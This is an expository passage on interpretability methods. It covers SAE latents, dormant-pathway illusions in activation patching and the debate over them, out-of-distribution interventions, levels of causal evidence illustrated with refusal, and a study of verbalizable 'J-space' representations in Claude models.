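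They distinguish value-like latents from pointer-like latents. A value-like latent is tied to particular information, such as the country that a city is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose result depends on the context. For example, if a list of random words contains "lamp river chair" and later repeats "lamp river", the model should copy "chair". In another list, the same operation should produce "spoon". Removing a latent that helps with copying would lower the logit of "chair" in the first case and "spoon" in the second. The latent does the same job both times, but no single change to the logits describes that job.

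In three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, latents rarely had consistent effects along one direction. Value-like latents more often had effects that varied along a few directions, while pointer-like latents mostly had scattered effects. There were only 4 to 78 pointer-like latents for each combination of task and SAE, and all the latents studied came from one layer of one model.

Steering by adding a pointer-like latent's direction might therefore do nothing useful on a prompt with nothing to copy, even if the model relies on that latent elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues, who separated latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. The "say smile" feature that turned a drawn smile into a frown belongs to the second kind.

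### When an intervention wakes a dormant pathway

Successful interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network whose output is a copy of its input, a single number. The network passes the input to its first and third hidden units and always leaves the second at zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it.

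Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in a value from a run on the input 5. We patch along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units equally, rather than patching a single unit. The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds 0.71 × 2.83 = 2 to each of those two units.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
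| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as it would if the direction carried the input to the output. But the network normally uses the third unit for that, and the patch left that unit at 1. The patch instead used the difference in the first unit between the runs to activate the second unit. The second unit is a dormant pathway, which means it can affect the output but normally doesn't, because it is zero on every normal input.

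Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For example, if Mary and John are out together and John hands something over, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output, in this case making the model prefer "John" to "Mary". Patching along the trained direction in the neurons of one MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching all of the block's neurons increased that preference by 8%.

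One direction is unlikely to carry information that the whole block doesn't pass on. The block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction in the preference fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding part.

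Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along dimensions that don't affect the next step, so a good direction may include some of them. They apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which is supposed to be the correct answer. After they remove the part that cannot affect the output, the patched output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

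That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But then the misleading direction also passes the check, because only one direction in this toy network can affect the output. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles.

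Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence, which doesn't depend on the toy network. The trained MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components can contribute to one answer, so a component that accounts for half of a preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, which trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. They are right that such a direction might not work for any other facts.

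### Activations outside their normal range

The patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs when the toy network runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce such states. For example, if a model's activations lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In language models, patching by average differences, SAE reconstruction and DAS all moved activations further from their normal distribution than ordinary variation did. The paper also notes that some steering experiments multiply a feature's activation by up to 15.

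When the unusual part of an activation lies in dimensions that later layers don't use, it doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, and call cases where an intervention activates a hidden pathway "pernicious". They had no general way to distinguish the two in real models.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested ways to detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The researchers added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether an intervention had succeeded because of them. Simple measures of how far the patched activation was from normal activations did not identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such measures did worse than chance,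 because the patched activations tended to be closer to normal when the intervention used a planted pathway.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has when the model naturally gives the same answer, then checked whether the intervention still worked. This test was good at detecting pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

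They also found that training a direction makes the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came through planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement did, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that normally carries the information. Dormant pathways of the kind this test can detect therefore seem uncommon in ordinary patching, but they seem to be a bigger concern when someone searches for a direction with a desired effect.

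### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence to explain how much such results can show. Its example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
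| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable at this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on others |

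An automated label is only evidence of association, even if it predicts activations on new text very accurately. Steering provides evidence from an intervention. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, the direction can control politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect carries over to other kinds of text, whether it is specific to the concept, and whether it combines sensibly with the model's other computations. The hex code test is a small example of the first two checks, because it relied on a prediction that feature A should matter on a new prompt.

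Different interventions can also support different claims about the same unit. As with denoising and noising, if adding a unit's activation makes the model refuse, the unit is sufficient for refusal in that setting, and if removing the unit stops the model from refusing, the unit is necessary on that prompt. The second test is easier in neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun exactly the same prompt. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, since later layers may compensate for the missing unit and make it look unimportant.

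Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs like "encodes". This pilot study mapped common verbs to the three levels, so it measures how readers might understand the claims, not how many are false.

### Representations that a model can report

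A model may be able to use some representations for many tasks and others for only one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, looked for representations that a model can put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

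At each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They averaged these rates of change over 1,000 prompts, then combined the result with the learned vector that gives each token its logit. Averaging isolates the model's general tendency to say a word, which a gradient on one prompt would mix with the way the model uses the concept in that prompt.

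Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from combinations of so few directions. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

To test whether the model reasons with these representations, the researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 two-step questions, similar replacements changed the answer as expected on 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

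Since the lens is built from effects on output words, we would expect its directions to have some effect on the answer. The researchers therefore found a direction for each intermediate concept a second way, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61% of trials, although that part typically contained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variation. Swapping the outside part changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is much stronger evidence than the lens readings alone that the model uses the J-space part in its reasoning.

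The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in questions of many different forms, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps of numbers worked particularly poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens doesn't find.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain makes it accessible to many processes at once. The study takes no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the study changed partly in response to questions they asked while writing it.

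The most relevant experiments test one piece of information in several tasks. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then said French when asked which language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still notice a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the model used it only for some of them.

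Character counting gave a different result. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, the lens showed essentially no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had information about line length in both cases, but for line breaks it used a representation outside the J-space. Anthropic also reports that with its J-space blocked, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore depend on the task, even when the text is the same and the model has the same information about it.
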